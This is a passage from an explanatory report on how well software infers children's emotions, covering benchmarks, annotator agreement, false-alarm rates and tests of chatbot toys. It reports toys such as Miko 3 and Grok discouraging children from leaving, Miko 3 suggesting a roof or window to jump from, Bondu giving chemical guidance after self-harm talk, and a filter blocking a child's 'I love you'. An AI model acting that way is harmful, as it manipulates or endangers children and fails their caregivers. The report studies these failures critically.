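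Evidence about autistic children is limited, despite the commercial interest. Dawel and colleagues list autism among the conditions in which people may produce expressions differently. Barrett and colleagues note that therapists often teach autistic people to recognise standard facial expressions, but the training transfers poorly to everyday life. Neither point establishes what a particular autistic child's face or voice reveals.

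A study of Prader-Willi syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects development and behaviour, gives a more direct warning. *Equivocal expression of emotions in children with Prader-Willi syndrome* compared 25 affected children with two groups of 25 typically developing children. In a task meant to elicit joy, children with one genetic form of the syndrome made more of the facial movements associated with fear, and children with another form made more of those associated with disgust. The differences were small in absolute terms, but software trained on typical children could classify them as negative emotion during something pleasant. The study does not tell us about autism.

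### Ground truth when the child cannot report it

Babies cannot report their feelings and toddlers can do so only crudely, so researchers need another way to determine what a child feels. They can infer the emotion from the situation, but children react differently to the same event. They can also take bodily measurements, but these do not identify specific emotions. Most often, researchers ask adults to watch or listen to the child and judge the emotion.

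Agreement among adults looks reassuring, and researchers often report it. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of clips on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, calculated in the same way as a system's chance accuracy. Suppose two raters each label 80 clips "neutral" and 20 "upset", and agree on 84 of the 100. Then pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A high kappa means the raters apply the labels consistently, but they could still be wrong about what the child feels.

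*Maternal depression symptoms as a context for longitudinal changes* (2026) reports a study in which infants saw four masks, including an evil queen and a glow-in-the-dark vampire, for ten seconds each. Coders scored the fear and sadness they saw in each infant's mouth, eyes and brows, and their scores correlated at .76 for facial fear and .88 for facial sadness. This shows that trained people can score the same facial movements similarly, as the study required, but not that a baby with a high fear score was afraid. Before scoring, each coder had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with one master coder, so part of the agreement came from training people to see faces as one expert did.

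Agreement can rise further when people choose an emotion from a short list, as annotators of emotion datasets usually do. Barrett and colleagues found much stronger agreement with this method than when people used their own words. Offered other options, people readily called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Annotators' standards can also drift as they work. In an experiment on faces ranging from neutral to scowling, people who saw more scowls became less likely to call a face "upset", and those who saw more neutral faces became more likely to. An annotator's label for a child's face may therefore depend partly on the faces she labelled just before.

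Dawel and colleagues draw a comparison with trustworthiness. People's impressions of who looks trustworthy affect votes and criminal sentences, yet they are poor guides to who behaves honestly.

Agreement among adults is still useful for some purposes. For example, a label that reflects how most caregivers would interpret a cry may help a monitor decide when to wake a parent. Barrett and colleagues conclude that infants' faces, voices and body movements together reliably signal distress, interest and arousal. A monitor would therefore have better evidence for reporting "your baby seems distressed" than "your baby is angry".

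Unlike babies, children who can talk can say what they feel. The girl in the invented example said she was scared, and although a child may not be fully truthful, her statement is better evidence of fear than a voice classifier's "sad" label is of sadness. Developers could ask older children soon after a recording how they felt, and store the answer with the parent's account and the annotators' votes. If a dataset stores only the majority vote, people who train models on it can't tell whether the child disagreed.

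## How accurate emotion recognition is on children

Software that only reproduces adults' judgements of a child's emotions could still be useful to parents if it does so reliably. Most research cannot show whether it does, because it studies adult speakers. *Speech emotion recognition in adults and children* (Gudivaka, Polipogu and colleagues) found that studies of emotion in speech paid limited attention to children and that labelled recordings of them were scarce. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) attributes the lack of standard tests for software that processes children's audio to the same shortage of public data. The main exception to this shortage is a set of German recordings that researchers have used since the 2000s.

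### The robot dog recordings

FAU Aibo contains recordings of 51 German children, aged 10 to 13 and from two schools, talking to Sony's robot dog Aibo. The children believed the dog was responding to their commands, but a human operator was making it perform a fixed sequence of actions (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009, *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*). The dog sometimes disobeyed, which provoked emotional reactions. The recordings include about 9.2 hours of speech, excluding pauses. Few datasets come closer to a child talking to a chatbot toy, although these children were older than most toy owners and wore good headset microphones.

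Five linguistics students listened to the recordings and labelled every word as "neutral" or as one of ten other states. A word received a label if at least three students agreed on it. Of the 48,401 words, 39,169 were neutral and 4,707 had no majority. The most common states after neutral were "emphatic", with 2,528 words, and "motherese", the soft voice that people use with babies and pets, with 1,260. Even with a disobedient robot, the children seldom showed the emotions that a toy maker would want to detect. Only 101 words were labelled "joyful" and 84 "angry", and none were labelled "surprised".

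Schuller and colleagues grouped the words into 18,216 short chunks and set two tasks for a public competition. In the harder task, software had to sort the chunks into anger, emphatic, neutral, positive and "rest". In the easier one, it had to separate negative chunks from all others. Emphatic speech counted as negative, so a child who firmly repeated a command could be classed as negative without being upset.

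Competitors trained their software on recordings from one school and tested it on recordings from the other, so no child appeared in both sets. Software that labelled every chunk "neutral" would have been 65.1% accurate on the harder task, so the organisers ranked entries mainly by unweighted average recall, which gives each label equal weight.

In *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (2024), Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues tested 43 models on the same data, from those using the 2009 feature sets to recent speech encoders.

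| System | Negative or not (guessing gives 50%) | Five groups (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, 2009 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| Competition winners, 2009 | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| Best 2009 entries combined | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Best models in the 2024 re-test | 71.7% | 45.4% |

The gains over the combined 2009 entries are smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the new scores. The comparison also favors the new models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran the five most promising models with 18 different settings each and reported the best result on the test data, which they describe as generally bad practice. Competitors in 2009 had 25 attempts each. Newer and larger models were not consistently better than older and smaller ones.

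The best model on the five-group task was a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Whisper had learned to transcribe many languages, including German, and the researchers suspect that it did well partly because it recognized the children's words. It may therefore not work as well in a toy for children whose language it transcribes badly.

Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller extended the study in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) and concluded that progress had levelled off after the current type of speech encoder arrived. The chunks that were hard for the models overlapped only modestly with those on which the human labellers disagreed. Software can therefore misjudge a child whose mood is clear to adults.

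### Newer models on the same children

Audio-language models, which accept both sound and text, have not improved on these scores. In *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) gave three open models the Aibo test without training them on it. From audio alone, the models scored between 20.6% and 25.3% on the five groups. Adding a short written description of each clip's pitch, energy and other acoustic properties raised the best score to 26.9%.

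The same model, with the same kind of description, scored 77.6% on IEMOCAP, a set of acted English conversations labeled with four emotions. Some of this gap comes from the labels, since "emphatic" and "rest" are odder categories than "angry" and "sad" for a model given no examples. The tests also didn't include the strongest commercial models. Even so, a toy maker who chose an audio-language model for its score on acted adult speech would have learned very little about how well it recognizes children's emotions. Tsangko and colleagues give the Aibo children's ages as 6 to 10, but the 2009 paper gives them as 10 to 13, so it's uncertain how well even this dataset represents the youngest users.

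*Emotion detection in children's speech using linguistic, paralinguistic and breathing features*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, reports similar results. The researcher recorded children's emotional speech and breathing and ran existing emotion models on the recordings. The models that used tone of voice did relatively poorly. Possible reasons include noise, the small amount of data and voice features designed mostly for adults. The children's breathing correlated with their scores on the Self-Assessment Manikin, a scale on which people rate their own feelings, but a soft toy would have trouble measuring a child's breathing.

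### Emotions, cries and other sounds in ChildVox

The broadest recent test is ChildVox, a May 2026 benchmark that combines 17 datasets. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on top of six audio and speech encoders and scored them by macro-F1. Five of the tasks involve emotion or the sounds from which a monitor might infer it. Random guessing in the same proportions as the true labels would score about one divided by the number of labels.

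| Task | Recordings | Lowest and highest macro-F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, happy, neutral or sad (C-BESD) | 70 children aged 6 to 12 | 0.532 to 0.892 | 0.25 |
| Cry from hunger, loneliness or discomfort (What's in a cry?) | 24 babies | 0.300 to 0.326 | 0.33 |
| Cry from hunger or something else (Donate-a-cry) | About 460 cries, 382 of them labelled "hungry" | 0.424 to 0.502 | 0.50 |
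| Six states, such as delighted or frustrated (ReCANVo) | Eight people aged 6 to 23 who speak few or no words | 0.359 to 0.446 | 0.17 |
| Crying, laughing, two kinds of babble, or other noise (SpeechMaturity) | Children in many countries | 0.620 to 0.722 | 0.20 |

A company would be most tempted to quote the 0.892 for C-BESD. It came from WavLM, a speech encoder similar in type to wav2vec 2.0. The largest version of Whisper scored only 0.532 on the same recordings, so "state-of-the-art speech AI" could describe either system. Whisper's ranking was the reverse on the Aibo data. This may be because Whisper relies on words, and the words in C-BESD reveal less about the emotion. BabyHuBERT and wav2vec-LB, two encoders trained on children's audio, scored about 0.66. Feng and colleagues adjusted the inner layers of WavLM and Whisper but not those of these two encoders, so the results don't show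 that training on children's audio is useless.

The emotions in C-BESD are almost certainly acted. Each child recorded exactly five utterances for each of six emotions in both Telugu and English, for a total of 4,200. Spontaneous speech is unlikely to produce such an even set, so the children were probably asked to speak in each emotion. Feng and colleagues then removed the utterances for disgust and fear, as researchers often do, so the benchmark has no label for fear.

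Results for the causes of crying are much worse. Three-way classification stayed at or below chance with all six encoders. Feng and colleagues had left out cries labelled as pain because there were too few of them, though parents would presumably want to know about pain most of all. On Donate-a-cry, a system that always answered "hungry" would get a macro-F1 of about 0.45, and four of the six encoders scored within about 0.03 of that. Neither result supports using a baby monitor to tell parents why their baby is crying.

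Detecting that a baby is crying is much easier. Zhang, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Employing self-supervised learning models for cross-linguistic child speech maturity classification*, trained models on clips from recorders worn all day by 222 children learning more than 25 languages. The best model reached an unweighted average recall of 74.2% on the five kinds of sound, against 20% for guessing. The training data made a large difference. The same type of model, trained on an older collection from 46 children, scored 60.8% on that collection's own test but only 49.8% on the harder clips from the larger one.

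ReCANVo contains home recordings of eight speakers with developmental disorders. Feng and colleagues split the data by utterance, so the same person's voice could appear in both training and testing, and the classifier could learn how that person sounds when frustrated. The best encoder still scored only 0.446. A new toy has no labelled sounds from its owner, so it would probably do worse.

Feng and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, on a smaller, balanced version of ReCANVo without training it for the task. Gemini scored 0.224, slightly above chance, whereas an open audio-language model they had trained on such data scored 0.514. They tried only a few settings and did not explore different prompts, so Gemini might score higher with better ones. But many toys send a child's speech to a general-purpose model in a similar way, without training it on nonverbal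 children.

Low scores don't always mean that the software is at fault. Feng and colleagues warn that annotators often disagree about the labels for ReCANVo, Donate-a-cry and SpeechMaturity. If the recorded cause of a cry is correct 70% of the time, a system that always found the true cause would appear to be only 70% accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on cries, laughs and babble, and found a kappa of 0.271 for all the clips and 0.375 after removing the clips with the most disagreement. Their best model agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

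The caveat is a better defense of the models than of the products. If adults cannot agree on why a baby is crying, a company has no reliable answer to test its cry detector against, and parents have no reason to trust the detector over their own guess.

### Why tidy recordings produce high scores

Schuller and colleagues got higher accuracy on the Aibo recordings when they left out unclear examples. In earlier experiments, they had used only the chunks on which most labellers agreed, and software sorted these into four groups with an unweighted average recall of over 65%. Recall rose to nearly 80% with only the clearest examples, and to more than 90% with two groups instead of four. On the full dataset, including the unclear chunks, the two-group baseline was 67.7%. The children and the robot were the same, so most of this difference came from the researchers' choice of examples.

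Acted speech has a similar effect. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained models on adult podcast clips and then tested them on new, acted recordings. Models usually do worse on unfamiliar data, but the best one scored 60.9% on the podcasts and 80.6% on EmoDB, a collection of acted German speech with very typical examples of each emotion. When the researchers added city noise as loud as the speech to the podcast clips, the best model's score fell to 54.6%. A bedroom is quieter than a street, but a television, a sibling or a blanket over the microphone could still make a child harder to hear.

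Emotions in everyday adult conversation are hard to recognize even without added noise. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three freely available models on 65 utterances by patients and their families. None of the models detected any of the cases of anger, fear or surprise, but there were only 12, so a larger sample might produce a few successes.

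In the clinic study, the choice of measure can hide this failure. The two best models labelled 61.5% of the utterances correctly. Scoring each emotion separately, by how often the model was right about whether it was present, gives an average of 87.2%. Most of that score comes from correctly not reporting rare emotions. A weighted version gives 92.5%, while a weighted score that rewards finding the rare emotions gives about 24%. All these scores are for the same answers to the same 65 utterances. A parent who reads that a toy recognises emotions with "92% accuracy" would need to know how the maker calculated that figure and how many frightened children were in the test.

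Researchers' stated purposes often go beyond their data too. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) lists the uses that papers on speech emotion give for their work, along with the recordings they tested it on. In 2020, for example, Song and Zheng named healthcare, education and voice assistants, but they tested their method on the Aibo recordings and another collection called eNTERFACE. Good results on recordings of children annoyed by a robot dog would not show that the method works on patients.

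### Faces, age and other differences between children

There is much less evidence on software that reads children's faces than on software that reads their voices, although robots such as Miko 3 have cameras. The closest comparison is a study of adults. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, recorded 52 young adults (average age 21) doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant. They compared these recordings with earlier ones of older adults doing the same kind of exercises. Their emotion recognition models used faces, voices and words.

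When Fournier and colleagues trained a model to predict emotion labels for either young or older adults and tested it on the other group, its performance fell to chance. Models did better across ages when they predicted how a person was evaluating the situation, such as whether it was unexpected or whether the person could cope with it. Training on both groups together did no better than training only on the group being tested. If emotion labels do not transfer between young and older adults doing the same exercises, a toy maker cannot assume that they transfer from adults to five-year-olds, whose faces and voices differ more.

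Fournier and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues on photographs of posed faces. Leaving an age group out of the training data affected how well the software read faces of that age, and training on more age groups usually helped it read the ages left out. Adding children's faces to the training data would therefore probably help, but posed photographs cannot show how well the software would then read the face of a child who is playing.

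Neither study measures how accuracy differs between children of different ethnic groups or between disabled and other children. The studies of Prader-Willi syndrome and cultural differences in the previous section give reasons to expect such gaps, but they examined people's expressions and judgements, not software. For sound, Zhang and colleagues' best model scored 70.7% on children in urban places and 67.8% on those in rural ones. Researchers often cannot make such comparisons because, as Feng and colleagues point out, many children's datasets do not fully document the children's backgrounds or developmental status.

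Accuracy also varies between individuals. In the 2025 study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, the models were considerably more accurate for some podcast speakers than for others, while the differences between the Aibo children were smaller. An average score can therefore hide a child whom the software nearly always misreads, and her parents could not tell this from the maker's published figure.

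### When the software mishears the words

A toy that infers emotion from a transcript depends on speech recognition, which also works less well on children. Researchers measure speech recognition mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, tested Nvidia's English speech recogniser on children of different ages, with and without a small add-on trained on children's speech. Without the add-on, the recogniser got 58.2% of words wrong at ages three to four, 34.2% at five to seven and 14.7% at eight to eleven. A single add-on for all ages cut the error rate to 37.4% at three to four and 14.9% at five to seven. Age may not account for the whole difference between the groups, because the eight-to-eleven group mostly read aloud while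 the younger children often said single words.

The invented example, "Mummy and Daddy shout and I'm scared", has seven words. At the error rates that Li found for a child of six, a recogniser would get two or three of them wrong without the add-on and one with it. A language model could still recognise fear if the recogniser got "Mummy" wrong, but without "scared" the transcript would describe shouting and not how the girl felt. The mistake would carry over into the toy's reply, the parents' app and the memory summary.

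Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of conversation. After further training on each dataset, the best speech recogniser got 14.8% of words wrong when pupils in the third to fifth grades talked to a virtual science tutor, and 40.2% wrong in interviews from a standard autism assessment. About half of the children interviewed had a diagnosis of autism, and most of the others had ADHD or another condition. The researchers had chosen the parts of the interviews about emotions and social difficulties, so the software made more mistakes in the kind of conversation that an emotion-reading toy is supposed to understand. The two datasets differed in the children's conditions, the subject and the style of talk, so it is impossible to separate the effects of these differences.

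Software must also work out who is speaking. In the same autism interviews, the best system had an error rate of 42.5% when labeling speech as the child's or the adult's. A toy that made similar mistakes could attribute a shouting parent's anger to the child, or put the parent's words in the child's transcript.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even software that performs far better than these tests suggest would give many false alarms, because distress is rare in most children's everyday speech. Suppose a toy records 1,000 utterances and the child is distressed in 20 of them. Software that detects 80% of distressed utterances (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of the others (its specificity) would flag 16 distressed utterances and 98 others.

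| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child is distressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Child is not distressed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, or 14%, although the software's overall accuracy is nearly 90%.

These assumptions overstate the accuracy of current systems. The best unweighted average recall on the easier Aibo task was 71.7%, compared with 85% for the hypothetical software. With a sensitivity and specificity of 72% each, the toy would catch about 14 of the 20 distressed utterances and raise about 274 false alarms, so only 5% of its alarms would be correct.

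Specificity matters most here because it applies to the 980 utterances without distress. If the maker raised it from 90% to 99% and kept sensitivity at 80%, about 62% of alarms would be right. For 90% of alarms to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.8%.

A maker could also program the device to alert parents only after two distress labels in a row. If the software's mistakes were independent, this rule would reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, but it would also lower the sensitivity from 80% to 64%. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the software will repeatedly mislabel a child whose ordinary voice resembles an upset one. The rule would reduce false alarms least for that child's parents.

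The share of correct alarms also depends on how common distress is where the software is used. In a clinic for anxious children, 200 of the 1,000 utterances might show distress. The original software would then raise 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be right. In the home with 20 distressed utterances, only one in seven would be right.

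## What devices do with an inferred emotion

A wrong guess about a child's feelings does little harm until a product acts on it. A company can use a guess to choose a toy's next reply, keep the child playing, inform or warn the parents, or decide what to sell the family. Testers can check replies by talking to a toy and warnings by reading the parents' app, but they cannot see what a company does on its own servers, so there is much less evidence about advertising and profiling.

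### Choosing the next reply

Chatbot toys change their replies when a child mentions a feeling. A language model can do this from the words alone, so a sympathetic reply does not prove that the company inferred or stored an emotion. Tests of these toys show how well they handle emotional conversation, regardless of the software that produces the replies.

The closest observations of real children come from a year-long project at the University of Cambridge's Faculty of Education, in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. They interviewed each child and a parent afterwards. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes several conversations about feelings that went badly. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, answered "Don't worry! I'm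 a happy little bot", and suggested they keep the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The toy also mistook parents' voices for the child's and failed to respond to some apparently important statements about feelings. Several children became visibly frustrated.

These mistakes probably have different causes. The device misheard the sad child, so a better grasp of emotional language would not have helped, although a reliable reading of the child's tone might have. The reply to "I love you" looks like a safety filter's message that was played aloud by accident. If so, the software may have recognised the words correctly and treated affection as something to block.

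The researchers kept the study small so that they could observe the play in detail. A study of fourteen children and one toy cannot show how often such failures happen or whether they affect a child's development, and Curio can change Gabbo's software at any time. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint on three- to five-year-olds' play with a generative AI toy, reports that children were affectionate towards the toy and curious about what it could perceive, and recommends following children over time. According to Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (2026), the Cambridge team found only seven previous studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, and only one of the toys in them is on sale.

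Adults posing as children have found more serious failures. Common Sense Media's researchers judged 27% of the replies from Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 inappropriate for children. The figure includes replies about drugs, unsafe role play and emotional subjects. Because the researchers asked about sensitive subjects as well as playing freely, it does not estimate how often a child would hear such a reply in ordinary play. In the organisation's poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of replies and the other a share of families. It may matter more that 33% of these parents were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

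When the testers mentioned being hurt or scared, some toys suggested talking to a trusted adult, some treated the statement as a game, and some refused to engage.

A toy can also respond to distress that isn't there. Stan's *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (2026) describes a BBC test of Doubao, a £75 plush toy marketed for children as young as three. A reporter who had been asking how babies are made asked it to define "sexual". The toy apparently misheard her and answered, "I can't help with killing you." It then told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. It apologised when she said she had not mentioned self-harm. The BBC could not find out who made the toy, so nobody could explain the reply. A reply like this might suit an adult chatbot user who was in danger, but it could frighten a three-year-old.

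### Keeping the child playing

Two of the three toys that Murray and colleagues could fully test in 2025 sometimes discouraged them from leaving. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the researcher went away, the robot said it would be very sad. Another time it made a scared face, moved as if shaking its head and suggested a new activity. When a researcher told it "I want to play with my friends", it showed a nursery-rhyme video, though Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko intended the video to draw children back. Curio's Grok, a plush rocket, answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. At other times both toys accepted a goodbye without objecting.

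In these exchanges the toy only performs an emotion of its own. A company can make a child feel guilty about leaving this way without inferring anything about her. The fear is that inferring her emotions would make such appeals more effective, for example by letting the software delay a goodbye when she sounds lonely. None of the tests found a toy doing this. Outside its "Let's Chat" mode, Miko 3 appeared to remember nothing from one prompt to the next, so it was poorly equipped to follow a child's mood.

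The fear is still reasonable, because comforting a child and keeping her playing can look the same. In the invented example, the company's memory summary includes the note that the girl "likes a story to calm down". A story may calm her, but it also makes the session longer. If the company compared two versions of the toy by minutes of use, it would tend to choose the one that kept frightened children talking longer, even if nobody had set out to exploit their fear. Companies that charge for access have a reason to measure use this way. Common Sense Media found that some toys advertised as always available limited free use to 30 hours a month. When a tester with a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, the toy sent several follow-up messages.

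Children don't always become attached to these toys. In the Cambridge sessions, children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, though Emily Goodacre, a researcher on the project, cautioned that this might reflect vivid imaginations. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a University of Washington study in which eight children aged six to eleven played with three Curio toys over two sessions and filled in comic panels about what might happen next. They were curious at first, but the toys often handled complex questions badly. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. The difference in the children's reactions might come from age, the setting or the small numbers, and neither study followed the children for long enough to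 see whether attachment grew or wore off.

In Common Sense Media's poll, 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions for their child and 56% said they did not. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the consequences of bots interfering with young children's bonds with caregivers were "unknown, but likely damaging". There is much better support for "unknown" than for "likely damaging".

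### Reports and alerts for parents

Some companies use a child's conversations to give parents "insights" into her development, interests or emotional state. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that sellers advertised some toys online as able to track a child's emotional growth. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts cited these listings in a letter of 23 November asking Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16. The listings prove only that sellers make this claim, and the evidence on children's speech gives good reason to doubt that the toys can do it.

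Common Sense Media's testers looked at the parents' apps for Bondu and Grem and found that the highlights did not reflect the range of topics they had discussed with the toys. They also object to the reasoning behind such reports, because a child who asks a toy about dinosaurs may love dinosaurs or may have learned that it gives good answers about them. Reports on emotion have the same problem, because a toy hears only a small and unusual part of a child's day. A girl who talks to her toy mainly at bedtime, when she is tired, could look sadder in the app than she is.

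A plausible mistake may do more harm than an obvious one. If the app in the invented example shows "sad", the girl's parents might ask whether something went wrong at school, when she had said that their shouting frightened her. Common Sense Media also warns that parents may trust the app over their own observations, and so miss a problem or worry about one that does not exist.

Alerts, unlike reports, concern a single urgent event. When a tester using an eight-year-old's account made a series of statements about self-harm, the toy Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals, asked follow-up questions and did not flag anything. Common Sense Media also found long delays in notifications described as "real-time". An alert that arrives the next morning may still help a parent talk to the child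 about her feelings, but it is too late to protect the child that night.

### Advertising and product profiles

The Miko 3 robot promotes paid products to children during play. Murray and colleagues found that it displayed four suggestions after each exchange, and that the fourth was sometimes for subscription content, such as Disney stories. The robot showed these suggestions to everyone, whether or not the family subscribed, so the practice does not depend on emotion inference.

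Common Sense Media claims that some AI toys share children's data with third parties for purposes that include advertising, but it does not name the toys or single out emotional data. Miko says it collects emotional states to improve the user's experience, a purpose broad enough to include product research.

Some people fear that companies will use a child's mood to sell things. There is no documented case, but this is weak evidence that no company does it, because the practice would be hard to detect. A company could record that a child often sounded bored at five o'clock and then suggest a paid game at that time, and a tester in the room would see only an ordinary suggestion. Watching the toy's network traffic would not settle the matter either, because the company could choose the suggestion on its server. Company records would be better evidence, and regulators are in a better position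 than researchers to obtain them.

### Uses with a stronger case

Emotion inference is easier to defend when it is limited to a narrow question and a responsible adult checks the result. When a baby monitor detects crying and wakes a parent, the parent finds out within a minute whether the alarm was right. Software that recognised the sounds of one nonverbal child could also help a new carer, if people who know the child had labelled the sounds. The low scores on recordings of nonverbal speakers show that software cannot yet do this reliably.

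Speech-based screening for anxiety and depression in young children could avoid some of the problems that affect toys. A clinician can give every child the same speaking task in a quiet room and compare the software's result with a specialist's diagnosis. That diagnosis draws on family interviews and a history of symptoms, so it is a much better ground truth than a stranger's impression of a short clip. A child who screens positive gets a proper assessment, and false alarms are less of a problem in a clinic where the condition is common. This would not justify running the same software on bedtime conversations, where the child would be doing something different and no clinician would check the result.

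Assistive glasses for autistic children infer the emotions of the people the child is talking to, rather than the child's own. A camera films their faces, and the software gives the child a cue about their expressions to help the child learn to read them. A good trial would compare the everyday social skills of children with and without the glasses. High accuracy on photographs would not be enough, because skill at recognising standard expressions often transfers poorly to everyday life. The cues could also teach a child the stereotype that a scowl means anger. The glasses also raise a privacy problem, because relatives and classmates may not know that their faces are being analysed. The EU AI Act treats medical and safety uses separately, as a later section explains.

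Toys may also help some children because they are not people. Spichak quotes Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago, on studies in which children anxious about reading found it easier to read to a social robot. She added that children still have to learn to read in front of humans. Some practitioners in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could eventually support children's language and communication. Neither benefit obviously requires a toy to infer emotions, but one that detected a child's frustration could slow down.

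### When a toy misses despair

A toy that ignored feelings would also be dangerous, which is a reason not to ban emotion inference from toys altogether, though a ban would be simplest. These toys are presented as friends, and young children tell friends about their troubles. Goodacre worries that a child may tell the toy about her feelings instead of telling an adult. If the toy misses or mishandles what she says, she gets no comfort from it and the adults never learn that she needed any. An ordinary teddy bear cannot answer, so a child has less reason to think that telling it is the same as asking for help.

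A toy can make matters worse by responding cheerfully to a warning sign. A Common Sense Media tester using an eight-year-old's account told the Miko 3 robot about liking to jump from high things and asked where else to jump from. It suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. The child in that scenario was not in despair, but a child in despair might ask the same question, and a system that considered only that sentence would have no reason to respond differently. This is the best argument for letting software consider a child's emotional state and what she said a few minutes earlier.

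Long conversations add to the danger, and a lonely child is more likely than most to have them. According to Murray and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer exchanges. Daily Voice reports the same pattern in the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's 2026 tests, where the filters of two of the seven toys, an AI panda and an AI bunny, weakened as the conversations continued. Kumma, the bear that had failed badly in 2025, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. This is an improvement for sexual content, but a child who mentions hurting herself needs an adult, and a toy that ends the conversation leaves her alone. The section on United States law covers the duties California has placed on companion chatbots.

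Software can detect warning signs without classifying every feeling. To catch the Bondu exchange about chemicals, the software only had to connect the question with the earlier statements about self-harm. It did not need a daily record of whether the child was happy, bored or cross. A toy maker can therefore limit detection to a short list of dangers, such as self-harm, abuse, serious injury or running away, and have the toy respond kindly to ordinary sadness without reporting it.

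### Detecting distress without keeping the conversation

Software must process what a child says to notice distress, but it does not necessarily have to store the child's words. A company can detect distress without storing them in several ways, each with a drawback.

| Where detection runs | What leaves the bedroom | What remains afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | Only an alert | The alert | Limited computing power, and no recording against which to check the alert |
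| On a server that deletes the speech at once | All the speech, or a transcript | The alert | The family depends on the company's promise to delete |
| On stored transcripts | All the speech, or a transcript | Conversations, labels and alerts | A long record of the child's private life |

The first design works much like a wake-word detector and would suit cry detection. Despair expressed in words is harder to detect, because the device would have to recognise a young child's speech and interpret it in context. A soft toy may not have the computing power for this, but a parent's phone or a home hub might, and the words would then stay in the home.

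Miko and Curio already promise something close to the second design for the step in which a language model writes the reply. Outsiders cannot easily verify that data has been deleted from a server. Promises about the device are easier to test, and some of them fail. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo photographed a researcher while in a "Minor Mode" that its maker says prevents new photographs.

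Deletion also makes it harder to measure the detector's mistakes. Parents can report false alarms, but nobody can report distress the software missed, because no recording of it exists. A company that kept nothing could still test the system before release with scripted conversations, as Common Sense Media's testers did, and with recordings from families who agreed to take part in a study. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the underlying model.

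A month of tearful evenings may reveal distress that a single one would not. To notice it, the software must keep some record, but this could be a weekly count of serious warning signs, stored on the device without the sentences that triggered them. Even a count is a record of a child's emotional life. Counting every "sad" label would be more intrusive, and false alarms are so common that the count would be nearly meaningless.

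The company must also decide who receives the alert. Parents are often the right choice, but the girl in the invented example is frightened of her parents' shouting, and an alert that quotes her could start another argument or lead her to stop talking about it. If her parents were violent, the alert could put her in danger. A message saying only that she seemed upset and might like some company would protect her better. The toy could also encourage her to talk to another adult she trusts, such as a grandparent or teacher, and tell her in simple words when it is going to notify someone. For suspected abuse, a company would need staff with safeguarding training to decide what to do, and they would have to see some of what the child had said.

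## How a child's conversation can become training data

A developer turns a child's conversation into training data by copying it into a training set, usually after cleaning or labelling it, and then running software that adjusts a model's parameters to fit that set. Storing the conversation alone does not change the model. When a toy uses a child's name the next day, its software has usually added a note about the child to a new prompt, and the maker has neither copied the conversation into a training set nor adjusted the model's parameters.

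In the invented example, the toy maker could pair the eleven seconds of audio with a correct transcript to improve speech recognition. It could also train an emotion classifier on the audio and the label "sad", but the classifier would learn a mistake, because the girl had said she was scared. It could fine-tune a language model on the transcript and the toy's kind reply, and the model would then tend to answer other frightened children in a similar way.

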